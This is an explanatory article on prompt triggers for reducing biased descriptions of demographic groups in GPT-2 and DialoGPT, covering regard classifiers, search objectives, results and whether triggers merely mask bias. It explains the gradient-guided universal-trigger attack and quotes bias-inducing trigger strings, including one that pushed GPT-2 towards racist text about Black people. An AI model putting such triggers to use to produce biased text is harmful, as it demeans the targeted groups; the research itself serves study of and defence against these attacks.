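# Trigger-based bias mitigation: prompt prefixes that reduce negative descriptions of demographic groups, and how far they generalise

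## What triggers and regard are, and what it means to mask a bias

Trigger-based bias mitigation is a way to make a language model write fewer negative things about the social groups that a prompt mentions. A developer places a short, fixed string of text, called the trigger, in front of the prompt without changing the model. The string often reads as nonsense because a computer search picks it only for its effect on the output. The first experiments, in 2020, used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Later ones tried hand-picked positive words and, more recently, plain instructions to be fair.

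It is fairly easy to check whether such a prefix works on the prompts it was developed for, but much harder to tell whether the effect extends to other prompts and whether the prefix removes the bias or only hides it.

### How a prefix changes what a model writes

GPT-2 learned a single task from a large body of text: predict the next word from all the words before it. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and a continuation made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the probability of the whole continuation is

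P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Placing a string t before x conditions each of these factors on t as well. A prefix therefore shifts the probabilities at every step of the continuation, including steps many words later.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever input comes with them. They called these sequences universal triggers. The search starts with a repeated filler word and uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that make the target output more probable. In a test on a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, placing three unrelated words before positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%.

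For GPT-2, they chose racist text as the target. Using the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, they found a nonsense string of six tokens that made the model write racist text even when the user's own words had nothing to do with race. They read 100 outputs and judged 98 of them racial or offensive, with 63 containing an explicitly racist statement. One of the six tokens names a racial group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 outputs. The full string also led to explicit racism in 58% of outputs from a version with 345 million parameters, which they had not used in the search.

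A search for strings that make a model's text worse across many inputs can also find strings that make it better. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted this search to produce two kinds of trigger. Bias-inducing triggers make text about one group more negative and text about another more positive, while mitigation triggers reduce negative text about all the groups in question.

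### Regard, and how a classifier labels it

Both kinds of search need a way to score how a text treats a group. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure called regard, which is how a text affects the social perception of the person or group it describes. Regard can be negative, neutral or positive. It differs from sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of the language, which can mislead. The sentence "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment, yet a reader thinks well of XYZ. Under the paper's guidelines for human annotators, regard depends on information about a person's own characteristics. A sentence in which a neighbour murders XYZ counts as neutral, since the reader learns nothing about what XYZ is like.

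Prompts in this line of work combine a demographic mention with a bias context. The demographic mention identifies the group, either directly, as in "The woman", or through a name typical of the group. The bias context is a neutral opening that invites a judgement, such as "was described as" or "worked as". Sheng and colleagues wrote ten bias contexts, five about respect and five about occupation. Human labels for sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 in the respect contexts but only at 0.70 in the occupation contexts, where the wording is usually neutral even though people look up to some jobs and down on others.

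Reading thousands of outputs by hand is impractical, so the researchers trained a classifier. Three annotators labelled each of 360 sentences in which "XYZ" replaced the group, so that the group's identity could not sway them, and 302 sentences received a clear negative, neutral or positive label. The researchers used these to adapt BERT, a Google language model often used to build classifiers. The recommended version takes a majority vote among three such models. In the project's code repository, *nlg-bias*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) report that its accuracy is 92% on development data and 80% on test data. The test set had only 30 sentences, so 80% means 24 correct labels.

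In 2020, Sheng and colleagues ran a larger check, comparing the classifier with fresh human labels on GPT-2's output. It caught 87% of the texts that people had marked negative, but people agreed with only 69% of its negative labels, and it missed about a third of the positive texts. It therefore labels texts negative more often than people do. Errors that are equally common for two groups distort each group's score and tend to shrink the measured difference between them, while errors that are more common for one group can create a difference or hide one.

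### Level and gap

Two numbers summarise a set of labels. The regard level is the average regard for one group, counting negative texts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. Some studies use the share of negative texts instead. The regard gap is the difference between two groups' levels. A fix can change either number without changing the other, as these invented figures show.

| | Level, group A | Level, group B | Gap |
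|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trigger 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Trigger 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Trigger 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Trigger 1 makes the model write more positively about every group, but the model still favours group B by the same amount. Trigger 2 closes the gap only by making the text about group B worse, and the text about group A does not improve. A study that reported only the gap would give triggers 2 and 3 the same score.

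Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the pattern of trigger 2 "levelling down". They wrote about systems that make decisions, such as cancer screening, and argued that the field levels down because it measures fairness only as the gap between groups. They propose instead a minimum standard that every group must reach. The equivalent for generated text would be a ceiling on the share of negative descriptions for any group, reported alongside the gap.

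If a trigger turns neutral texts into very positive ones, average regard rises even when the model writes as many negative texts as before. The share of negative texts shows whether they have become less common.

### What a prompt can and cannot fix

A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the numbers set by training. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how prompting affects gender bias in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used sentences containing a pronoun and two occupations, and measured how much more often a model picked a given occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They tested each sentence alone and then with ordinary task instructions around it. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the instructions reduced the average skew from about 22% to about 10%. Yet in every model, the skews of the 40 occupations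 with and without instructions correlated at 0.94 or higher, which means the pattern of bias across occupations stayed largely the same.

So a trigger cannot remove bias from the model itself, and anyone who runs the model without the trigger gets the old behaviour back. Triggers can still be useful, because if a developer puts one before every message, users only ever see the output produced under it. A trigger should therefore be judged by whether that output is unbiased, and over how wide a range of uses. A trigger masks bias when it closes the gap on the measure that the researchers targeted but the bias persists under other measures, cues or contexts. The same worry applies to other interventions. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, observed that nobody fully knew how far training on human feedback, a much heavier intervention, removes bias and how far it hides it.

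Five tests help to tell the difference: unseen names, other groups, other contexts, other measures of bias, and the model's internal representations.

A search that uses only a few names may find a trigger that works for those names and no others. To test for this, researchers can hold some names back, run the search on the rest, and compare the results for the two sets. The same concern applies to phrases, since many expressions can refer to the same social group ("man", "guy", "male"), but an experiment often uses just one.

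Reducing one kind of bias may worsen another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models. Each time, they targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, then measured all four kinds. Their benchmark, StereoSet, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype, and whether it assigns a higher probability to either than to an irrelevant sentence. The combined score for bias and coherence got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on untargeted dimensions, and improved significantly on the targeted dimension in only 20.6% of cases. Those figures pool all four methods, three of which alter the model's activations or weights. The fourth, a written instruction with examples, lowered the targeted stereotype score in 45% of runs.

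One type of prompt is not enough to test a trigger. In the 2019 experiments of Sheng and colleagues, GPT-2 produced more negative text about men than about women in respect contexts, but more about women than about men in occupation contexts. A trigger tuned on one set of prompts could therefore appear to work while leaving the opposite bias in the other. Short test prompts differ even more from real writing. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation bias with three realistic tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for learners of English. Across seven models, choosing the least biased model by the standard tests identified the best performer on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tested an instruction to avoid stereotypes while models invented characters. The instruction changed the pattern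 of bias on some dimensions but produced no statistically significant improvement on any.

**Other measures.** People who profess egalitarian views can still show biased associations. The Implicit Association Test measures these through reaction times: people typically sort words faster when "Black" shares a response key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the test to text by asking a model to match a pair of names, such as John and Sara, with a list of words such as "professional" and "kitchen". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most current models that pass explicit tests of bias still produce biased associations on this task. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces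 some of this bias, but not all of it. Similarly, a good regard score under a trigger is evidence about regard, and other measures of bias need to be checked separately.

**Internal representations.** The classic demonstration is *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examines word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the line from "she" to "he". One debiasing method set that component to zero for words that ought to be neutral. Another trained new vectors to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users could discard. Both methods did very well on the measure they targeted.

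Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any gender information. The clusters still matched the original gender bias for 92.5% of words with the first method, compared with 99.9% before debiasing, and for 85.6% with the second, compared with 100%. Random sorting would give about 50%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% for the first method and 96.5% for the second. The vector for "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to those for "receptionist" and "caregiver". They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

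Something similar appears in modern models whose decisions look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were nearly identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Inside the model, though, the average difference between the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer and shrank to almost nothing only at the last one. Amplifying that difference and adding it back at the middle layers turned nearly all the tested approvals for White names into denials. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group were much smaller and flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the signal concerns race and not just spelling.

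This test is relevant to triggers too, because a model computes its internal representations afresh from each input, including the trigger, even though its weights stay fixed. A bad result shows that the material for unfair output is still present, not that the output is unfair. How easily that material affects a decision varies by model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also combined equal approval rates with a growing internal difference, but its approvals for Black names were the easiest to flip. The difference also grew in Llama-3.1, but the researchers could not reliably flip its decisions.

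## Finding triggers that induce or reduce bias in GPT-2

Sheng and colleagues published the first mitigation triggers in November 2020, using a trigger search on the smallest version of GPT-2. They studied three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. They represented each group with a single phrase, such as "The man" or "The Black person". For each pair, they looked for one mitigation trigger and two bias-inducing triggers, one in each direction. They used the same search procedure for every trigger and changed only the objective, the formula that scores how good a trigger is.

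### How the search works

The search starts from a trigger of fixed length, here "the the the the the the". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^28 possible six-token triggers, far too many to test. Wallace and colleagues, who designed the original procedure, therefore change one token at a time and use the model's gradients to choose which replacements to test. The loss is a number that falls as the target texts become more probable, so a lower loss means a better trigger.

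1. Put the current trigger in front of the prompts and compute the loss, along with its gradient at each trigger position.
2. At the first position, estimate for every token in the vocabulary how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. Shortlist the best candidates. For GPT-2, Wallace and his co-authors shortlisted 100.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token in place, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss if it improves on the current token.
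4. Move one position to the right and repeat, going back to the start after the last position.
5. Stop when no swap lowers the loss any further.

The estimate in step 2 relies on embeddings. GPT-2 converts every token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version, and computes everything else from those lists. The gradient g at a trigger position gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each number in that position's embedding increased slightly. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, then

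estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight slope around the current token. One gradient calculation serves the whole vocabulary, because each further candidate costs only one multiplication of this kind.

Here is one swap with invented numbers and two-dimensional embeddings. The current token is "the", with embedding (1, 1). The gradient is (2, −1) and the loss is 50.

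| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nature" | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −3 | 47.8 |
| "news" | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 0 | not computed |
| "sports" | (−2, 1) | (−3, 0) | −6 | 51.2 |

For "nature", the estimate is (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3. With a shortlist of two, the search drops "news" and runs the model with the other two candidates. "Sports" has the better estimate, but it raises the loss. "Nature" lowers the loss to 47.8, so it replaces "the".

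*GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes errors like the one for "sports" to distance, because a first-order estimate is most accurate near the current embedding and many tokens lie far from it. In the example, "sports" is about twice as far from "the" as "nature" is. The search therefore checks its shortlist by running the model. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that running the model on every candidate would give exact results but take too long, while the gradient is fast but approximate. Combining the two gives most of the accuracy and speed, but it requires access to the model's parameters, so it doesn't work on models that a company offers only through a website or a paid interface.

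Sheng and colleagues excluded tokens containing punctuation or digits, because triggers with parentheses and similar marks led to poorer text. They also tried starting from random tokens and working from right to left, but found that starting with repeated copies of "the" and working from left to right was most effective. A search took one to two hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti gaming graphics card.

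The search stops at a trigger that no single swap on the shortlist would improve, though a better trigger may exist. Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from several random triggers and reached similar losses each time, which suggests that many triggers work about equally well.

Two recent studies indicate how much the gradient contributes. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used the same kind of estimate on Google's Gemma 2 2B to find prompts that activate chosen features inside the model. Among tokens sampled from the top 1,024, a higher rank barely affected the chance that a swap would help, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the highest ranks. Runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different prompts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) revisited the attack on a film-review classifier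 and compared the gradient search with a crude alternative, drawing random words and keeping those with the best loss. On positive reviews, the random method cut accuracy from 91% to 11% and the gradient search cut it to 9%. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where the random method cut accuracy from 89% to 20% and the gradient search cut it to 9%.

The words in a trigger depend partly on chance, so a second search could produce different words with a similar score.

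### Two objectives built from the same parts

Wallace and his co-authors had used racist statements as their target texts. Sheng and colleagues used the 302 sentences whose regard annotators had labelled for the 2019 classifier: 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive. In each sentence they replaced the placeholder "XYZ" with the phrase for the relevant group.

They then defined a quantity F, which measures how probable the model finds the target texts of a given regard when the prompt mentions a given group. For regard r and group d,

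F(r, d) = Σ log P(yᵢ | t, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here t is the trigger, x is a prompt that mentions group d, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a target text with regard r. The sum covers every token of every such text. Suppose a target text has two tokens, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the text contributes −2.30 − 1.61 = −3.91 to the sum. If a trigger doubles the probability of the first token to 0.2, the contribution rises to −3.22. F is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the target texts are.

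Adding an F term to the objective favours triggers that make those texts more probable, and subtracting it favours triggers that make them less probable. To turn the model against group 1 and in favour of group 2, the search maximises

α[F(neg, 1) + F(pos, 2)] − β[F(pos, 1) + F(neg, 2)]

To reduce negative text about both groups, it maximises

α[F(neu, 1) + F(pos, 1) + F(neu, 2) + F(pos, 2)] − β[F(neg, 1) + F(neg, 2)]

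The weights α and β set the balance between the added and the subtracted terms. The researchers tried combinations of 0, 1 and 2, judged the resulting text, and settled on 1 for both. With those weights, the two objectives differ only in the signs of their terms:

| Term | Inducing objective | Mitigating objective |
|---|---|---|
| Negative texts, group 1 | + | − |
| Neutral texts, group 1 | absent | + |
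| Positive texts, group 1 | − | + |
| Negative texts, group 2 | − | − |
| Neutral texts, group 2 | absent | + |
| Positive texts, group 2 | + | + |

Apart from the neutral texts, the objectives for inducing and reducing bias treat group 2 in the same way but have opposite signs for group 1. Swapping the two groups in the inducing objective gives a trigger for the opposite bias.

Both formulas depend only on the probabilities of 302 particular sentences, not on what GPT-2 goes on to write. These sentences stand in for everything else the model might write with the same regard. In 2023, Esiobu and colleagues instead used a classifier to sort the tested model's own outputs into desirable and undesirable, then used those outputs as targets.

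### The mitigating objective leaves out the gap

The abstract of the 2020 paper describes mitigation as equalising biases between groups. The formula does something different, as becomes clear when its terms are grouped by demographic. For each group d, let

S(d) = α[F(neu, d) + F(pos, d)] − βF(neg, d)

The mitigating objective is then simply S(1) + S(2). Call this total T, and call the difference between the groups G = S(1) − S(2). It follows that S(1) = (T + G)/2 and S(2) = (T − G)/2. Adding them gives

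S(1) + S(2) = (T + G)/2 + (T − G)/2 = T

and G cancels out. The objective has the same value whether the two groups' scores are equal or far apart.

Suppose two groups start with equal scores. Trigger A raises both scores by 10, while trigger B raises one by 16 and the other by 4. Both triggers add 20 to the total, so they are equally good by this objective, although B creates a gap of 12 between the groups. A third trigger with gains of 18 and 4 would rank above both because it adds 22.

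The logarithms inside F do not make up for the missing term. Raising the probability of a positive token from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the objective, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only about 0.10. An equal absolute increase in the probability of positive texts therefore counts for more in the group where they are less likely. But an equal absolute decrease for negative texts also counts for more where they are less likely, which is in the group that the model already treats better.

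Sheng and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that making text about both groups less negative is a means of narrowing the gap, that the formula does not directly target the relative amount of bias, and that the narrowing is an empirical result. Some later accounts leave out this distinction. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), for example, describes the method as a search for triggers that minimise the difference in regard scores.

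The gap could shrink as a side effect in at least two ways. First, the share of negative texts cannot fall below zero, so lowering it for both groups tends to narrow the gap. If a trigger halves the share for both groups, from 40% and 30% to 20% and 15%, the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but the model still writes negative text about the first group a third more often than about the second. Second, a strong trigger could outweigh the words that name the group, so that the model writes much the same thing about everyone. Neither effect is certain to carry over to new prompts.

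A search that targeted the gap would need a term for it, such as

maximise S(1) + S(2) − λ|S(1) − S(2)|

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, trigger A still scores 20 but trigger B drops to 14. With λ = 1, the expression equals twice the lower of the two scores, so a trigger can improve it only by helping the group that is worse off. That is close to the minimum standard that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose. Above 1, the penalty begins to favour levelling down. At λ = 2, trigger B scores −4, while a trigger with gains of only 4 for each group scores 8, even though nobody does better under it than under B.

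Penalties of this kind existed before the 2020 paper. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) added one to training to reduce differences in sentiment between groups, and reported a trade-off between fairness and semantic similarity, one of its measures of text quality. They remain in use. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) trains language models with a weighted term that pushes the likelihoods of contrasting words such as "man" and "woman" towards the same value. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) takes prompts that differ only in the group they name and minimises the divergence between the model's next-word probabilities:

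loss = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the distribution of next-word probabilities for the i-th prompt, p̄ is the average over all n prompts, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only when changing the group does not change the next-word probabilities. This is strict, since the loss also penalises harmless differences such as "his" and "her".

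All three methods change the model's weights, but a trigger search could use a similar term without doing so. Cardoso and colleagues did something comparable when they searched for prompts that activate two features at once. They raised each activation to the power 0.1, added the results, and raised the sum to the power 10, which rewards balance in a way that simply adding the activations does not. Applied to the gains of triggers A and B, this formula gives about 10,240 for (10, 10) and about 8,390 for (16, 4), so the search would choose the balanced trigger.

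### Results for gender, race and sexual orientation

To test the triggers, Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts for each of the six groups under each of four conditions, or 24,000 in all. The conditions were no trigger, the mitigation trigger, an inducing trigger that reinforced GPT-2's existing bias, and an inducing trigger that worked against it. The 2019 regard classifier labelled the texts.

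Without a trigger, GPT-2 wrote more negative text about men than about women, about Black people than about White people, and about gay people than about straight people. The mitigation triggers reduced the gap in all three pairs, and the model wrote less negative text overall. In all three pairs, one set of inducing triggers widened the existing gap and the other reversed it. The size of the effects varied greatly from pair to pair. The researchers thought this might be because tokens are discrete, so a search cannot adjust a trigger smoothly.

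These results apply to a narrow set of prompts. The researchers used all ten bias contexts to search for triggers but, to reduce noise, evaluated them only on the five about respect. This matters most for gender, because Sheng and colleagues had found in 2019 that GPT-2's gender bias reversed in occupation contexts. The 2020 evaluation does not show how the gender trigger affected descriptions of women's jobs. Every test prompt had also been used in the search, with the same phrase for each group, so the experiment shows that the triggers work on the prompts used to find them, but not whether they work on others. In a later chatbot experiment with people's names, reported in the same paper, the researchers did hold back some prompts.

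**Human ratings.** According to the code repository, Sheng and colleagues trained this version of the classifier on one of the files that later supplied target texts for the trigger search. A trigger could therefore steer GPT-2 towards the kind of sentence the classifier had learned to label positive, whether or not people would agree. Human ratings offer some protection against this.

The researchers took 100 texts for each group and condition, 2,400 in total, and asked three paid annotators to rate the regard of each one. Agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 across all six answer options. It rose to 0.53 among the 5,672 ratings (of 7,200) that were plainly negative, neutral or positive. After the researchers dropped texts without a clear majority for one of those three labels, 59 to 100 remained for each group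 and condition.

The human ratings showed the same trends as the classifier. Across the 24 combinations of group and condition, the average human rating and the average classifier score had a rank correlation of 0.69. This is good evidence that the triggers had real effects, because the averages under inducing and mitigation triggers were far apart in both the human ratings and the classifier scores. It is weaker evidence about small gaps left after mitigation. If about 30% of the texts are negative, a comparison of two groups with 80 texts each has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 texts each, the margin falls to about 4 points, but those texts are labelled by the classifier instead of people.

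Although the triggers are nonsense, they had little effect on how grammatical annotators found the generated texts. Annotators rated half of the same texts for grammar on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means no errors. Texts without a trigger averaged 4.8 or 4.9, depending on the group. The averages were 4.9 or 5.0 with a mitigation trigger and ranged from 4.7 to 5.0 with inducing triggers. The guidelines told annotators that a text need not make sense to be grammatical, so these scores don't measure whether the model kept to a sensible subject.

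*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* compares the trigger method with other ways to reduce gender bias in GPT-2. The paper proposes a rival method, but it tests the triggers on more varied prompts and with more measures than the original trigger paper did.

| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with trigger | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in regard | 3.74 | 3.01 | lower |
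| Difference in sentiment | 2.84 | 2.71 | lower |
| Difference in toxicity | 1.02 | 0.94 | lower |
| Hellinger distance | 15.24 | 20.99 | lower |
| StereoSet combined score | 81.79 | 90.69 | higher |

Under the trigger, the gap in regard between men and women narrowed by about a fifth, and the gaps in sentiment and toxicity narrowed slightly. However, the model's word choices for the two groups became less alike. The Hellinger distance between its word probabilities for prompts about men and for prompts about women, measured from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap), rose by more than a third.

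That at least partly fits the definition of masking. The StereoSet score suggests otherwise, although the study notes that critics have questioned that benchmark. The study also reports that the triggers were "not robust with different prompts" and that they doubled GPT-2's text generation time.

Text can stereotype a group without expressing low regard for it. In an example from the 2020 paper, GPT-2 with the gender mitigation trigger wrote that "the woman was known for her work on the kitchen". Few readers would think less of her for this, so a measure of regard is unlikely to rate it as negative, but the stereotype is plain. A single example cannot show how common such cases were.

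### The triggers change the subject

The words of a trigger influence what the model writes about. The mitigation trigger for race contained "Leica" (a camera brand), "natureconservancy", "EDITION" and some Chinese and Japanese characters. Sheng and colleagues counted the most frequent words in the resulting texts and found that words about photography and nature were common in texts about both Black and White people. In one text, a Black person was described as known for "their love of nature".

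The trigger may reduce bias partly by changing the subject. A model writing about nature photography has fewer occasions to describe anyone as a criminal, whatever associations it has with the person's race. If so, the trigger would be avoiding the contexts in which the bias shows, and the bias could return when a user's prompt brought the model back to crime or work. The content shift is also a practical problem, because developers who want fairer descriptions of people seldom want to limit them to photography. The 2020 paper did not measure how much of the effect came from the change of subject, though later work on a German trigger did measure content shift.

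With the bias-inducing triggers, GPT-2 described Black and White people differently even when the texts shared a subject. The trigger that induced bias against Black people, "Ministers UNESCO lang stressed MemorTIT", led to texts about international relations for both groups, but frequent words for Black people included "terrorist" and "criminal", while those for White people included "diplomat" and "strong". The trigger for the opposite bias, "Konami Overwatch Blade Asylum Tropical GAME", led to texts about video games, in which the frequent words for White people were slightly more negative.

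Some triggers seem to work by evoking situations in which one group is usually the wrongdoer. The trigger that favoured gay people over straight people included "insensitive" and "LGBT", and with it, GPT-2 described a straight person as a "bigot". The trigger that favoured women over men contained "LGBTQ", "Women" and "educators". Both sets of words suggest writing about discrimination, where a model trained on web text would plausibly have seen straight people and men described as the offenders.

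The researchers saw two uses for triggers that induce bias. The first is to find subjects in which a model treats groups unequally, so that developers can add balancing examples about those subjects to the training data. International relations would be a candidate for GPT-2. But a search stops at one of many triggers that would work, so it finds a subject where unequal treatment is easy to produce, which may not be the subject where it is worst.

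The second use is to measure how easily someone could make a model produce biased text. It was harder to induce bias in GPT-2 against White people than against Black people, and this gap was larger than the one between straight and gay people. Sheng and colleagues suggested that such differences partly reflect how biased the model already is. They also described their results as a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, because a better search might find stronger triggers.

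## Mitigation triggers in a chatbot: do they hold for other people's names?

In the GPT-2 experiment, Sheng and colleagues tested each trigger on the same phrases they had used to find it. In a second experiment in the same 2020 paper, they searched for triggers using some people's names, then tested the triggers on both those names and others. This experiment used DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft made by training GPT-2 further on Reddit conversations. The version they used has 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

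### Eighty names and five questions

People seldom call someone "the Black person" in conversation, so the researchers replaced such phrases with first names. They took 80 names from *Freakonomics*, a 2005 book by Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, with 20 each for Black women (such as Shanice), Black men (DeShawn), White women (Molly) and White men (Jake). They also turned the bias contexts into questions, so that "was known for" became "What was Molly known for?" They used only the five contexts about respect, so the experiment does not cover descriptions of people's jobs.

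For race, the researchers had 40 Black and 40 White names. They used 16 randomly chosen names from each group in the search and held back the other 24. They did the same for gender, with 40 women's and 40 men's names. During the search, they cycled through the 16 names when filling in the target sentences so that the trigger would not depend on any one name. They reused their GPT-2 objective, which rewards neutral and positive text about both groups but has no term for the gap between them.

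The search produced the trigger "MITkjRole Advent agile pace" for race and "FansRIC Dharma minimalist agile beginners" for gender. The regard classifier then labelled DialoGPT's answers with and without a trigger. Without a trigger, DialoGPT gave 2,000 answers about Black names and 2,000 about White names, or 50 per name if the researchers divided them evenly.

### Regard rose for seen and unseen names

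These are the average regard levels for race, on the scale from −1 to 1. Each cell shows the result without the trigger, then the result with it.

| Names | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seen names per group | 0.28 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 0.05 → 0.00 |
| 24 unseen names per group | 0.31 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.51 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| All 40 names per group | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.01 |

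And these are the levels for gender:

| Names | Women's names | Men's names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seen names per group | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.36 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| 24 unseen names per group | 0.29 → 0.59 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| All 40 names per group | 0.31 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.00 |

Both triggers raised regard for unseen names as well as seen ones. The race trigger raised it by an average of about 0.23 for seen names and 0.17 for unseen names. The gender trigger raised it by about 0.21 for seen names and 0.26 for unseen names.

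Not all of the gaps shrank. On unseen names, the race gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02 and changed direction, leaving Black names slightly ahead. The gender gap on unseen names fell from 0.06 to 0.02 and also changed direction, but on seen names it grew from 0.02 to 0.03. The overall gender gap is 0.00 because men's 0.03 lead across 16 seen names cancels out women's 0.02 lead across 24 unseen names (16 × 0.03 = 24 × 0.02).

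Sheng and colleagues report only average regard for this experiment, not the share of negative answers. A rise from 0.30 to 0.53 could come entirely from neutral answers turning positive, so the averages do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer negative answers.

A chatbot can also describe groups differently even when their average regard scores are equal. *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), a study of names in chatbots, set the stricter standard that a model should not favour any word or topic because of the gender or race associated with a name. A chatbot that described every woman as a beloved teacher and every man as a respected engineer would fail that standard, though its regard gap could be zero.

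The researchers had trained the regard classifier on text from GPT-2, so they checked it on 200 of DialoGPT's answers, half generated without a trigger and half with the race trigger. Three annotators labelled each answer. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.51, was slightly better than for GPT-2's text. For the 168 answers with a clear majority label, the human and automatic labels had a rank correlation of 0.66. This is reasonable support for the large rise in regard, but little support for differences of one or two hundredths. The check did not include the gender trigger.

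The triggers again seem to have influenced what the model wrote about. In one example from the paper, DialoGPT without a trigger answered the question about Shanice with "Fighting people?" With the race trigger, which begins with "MIT", it described her as a professor at MIT. Its description of Molly changed from "a great writer and comedian" to an administrator at a small consulting firm. The researchers hand-picked the examples generated without a trigger, so these are illustrations and not typical cases. Both triggers contain "agile", a word common in business writing, which may have steered the answers towards people's jobs.

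A question about an unknown Shanice has no correct answer, so changing the subject does little harm in this test. Changing the subject matters more when a user wants a reply to something specific. In a later paper, *Nice Try, Kiddo*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) searched for a new trigger, meant to make DialoGPT less likely to produce personal attacks when replying to Twitter posts. They tested it on posts about Black Lives Matter, MeToo, veganism and working from home. The trigger reduced attacks on the posts' authors, according to both a classifier and human annotators, but it did less well than a method that steers the chatbot away from phrases typical of attacks as it writes.

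Annotators also rated the replies' relevance to the posts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 without the trigger and 3.0 with it. Relevance fell most for posts about veganism, from 3.2 to 2.8, but rose for posts about working from home, from 2.6 to 2.8. With only 25 replies per topic in each condition, this is weak evidence that the trigger makes replies slightly less relevant. Replies with the trigger were slightly more coherent, at 4.4 against 4.3.

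### How much of the change could be chance

Any two sets of 40 names will differ a little in average regard, even if race has no effect. To find out how much, Sheng and colleagues pooled the 80 names, split them at random, along with their answers, into two sets, and calculated the gap. They did this 100 times, before applying any trigger. The random gaps averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

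The actual race gap was 0.07, or about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly 2% of the time. The paper reports a far stronger result for race, with a z-score of 22.7 (22.7 standard deviations) and a p-value of 1.7 × 10^−114. For gender, it reports a z-score of 12.2.

Those figures look about ten times too large. They nearly match what comes out if the standard deviation is first divided by the square root of the number of random splits:

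| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without a trigger | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gap ÷ 0.03 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gap ÷ (0.03 / √100) | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| z-score in the paper | 22.7 | 12.2 |

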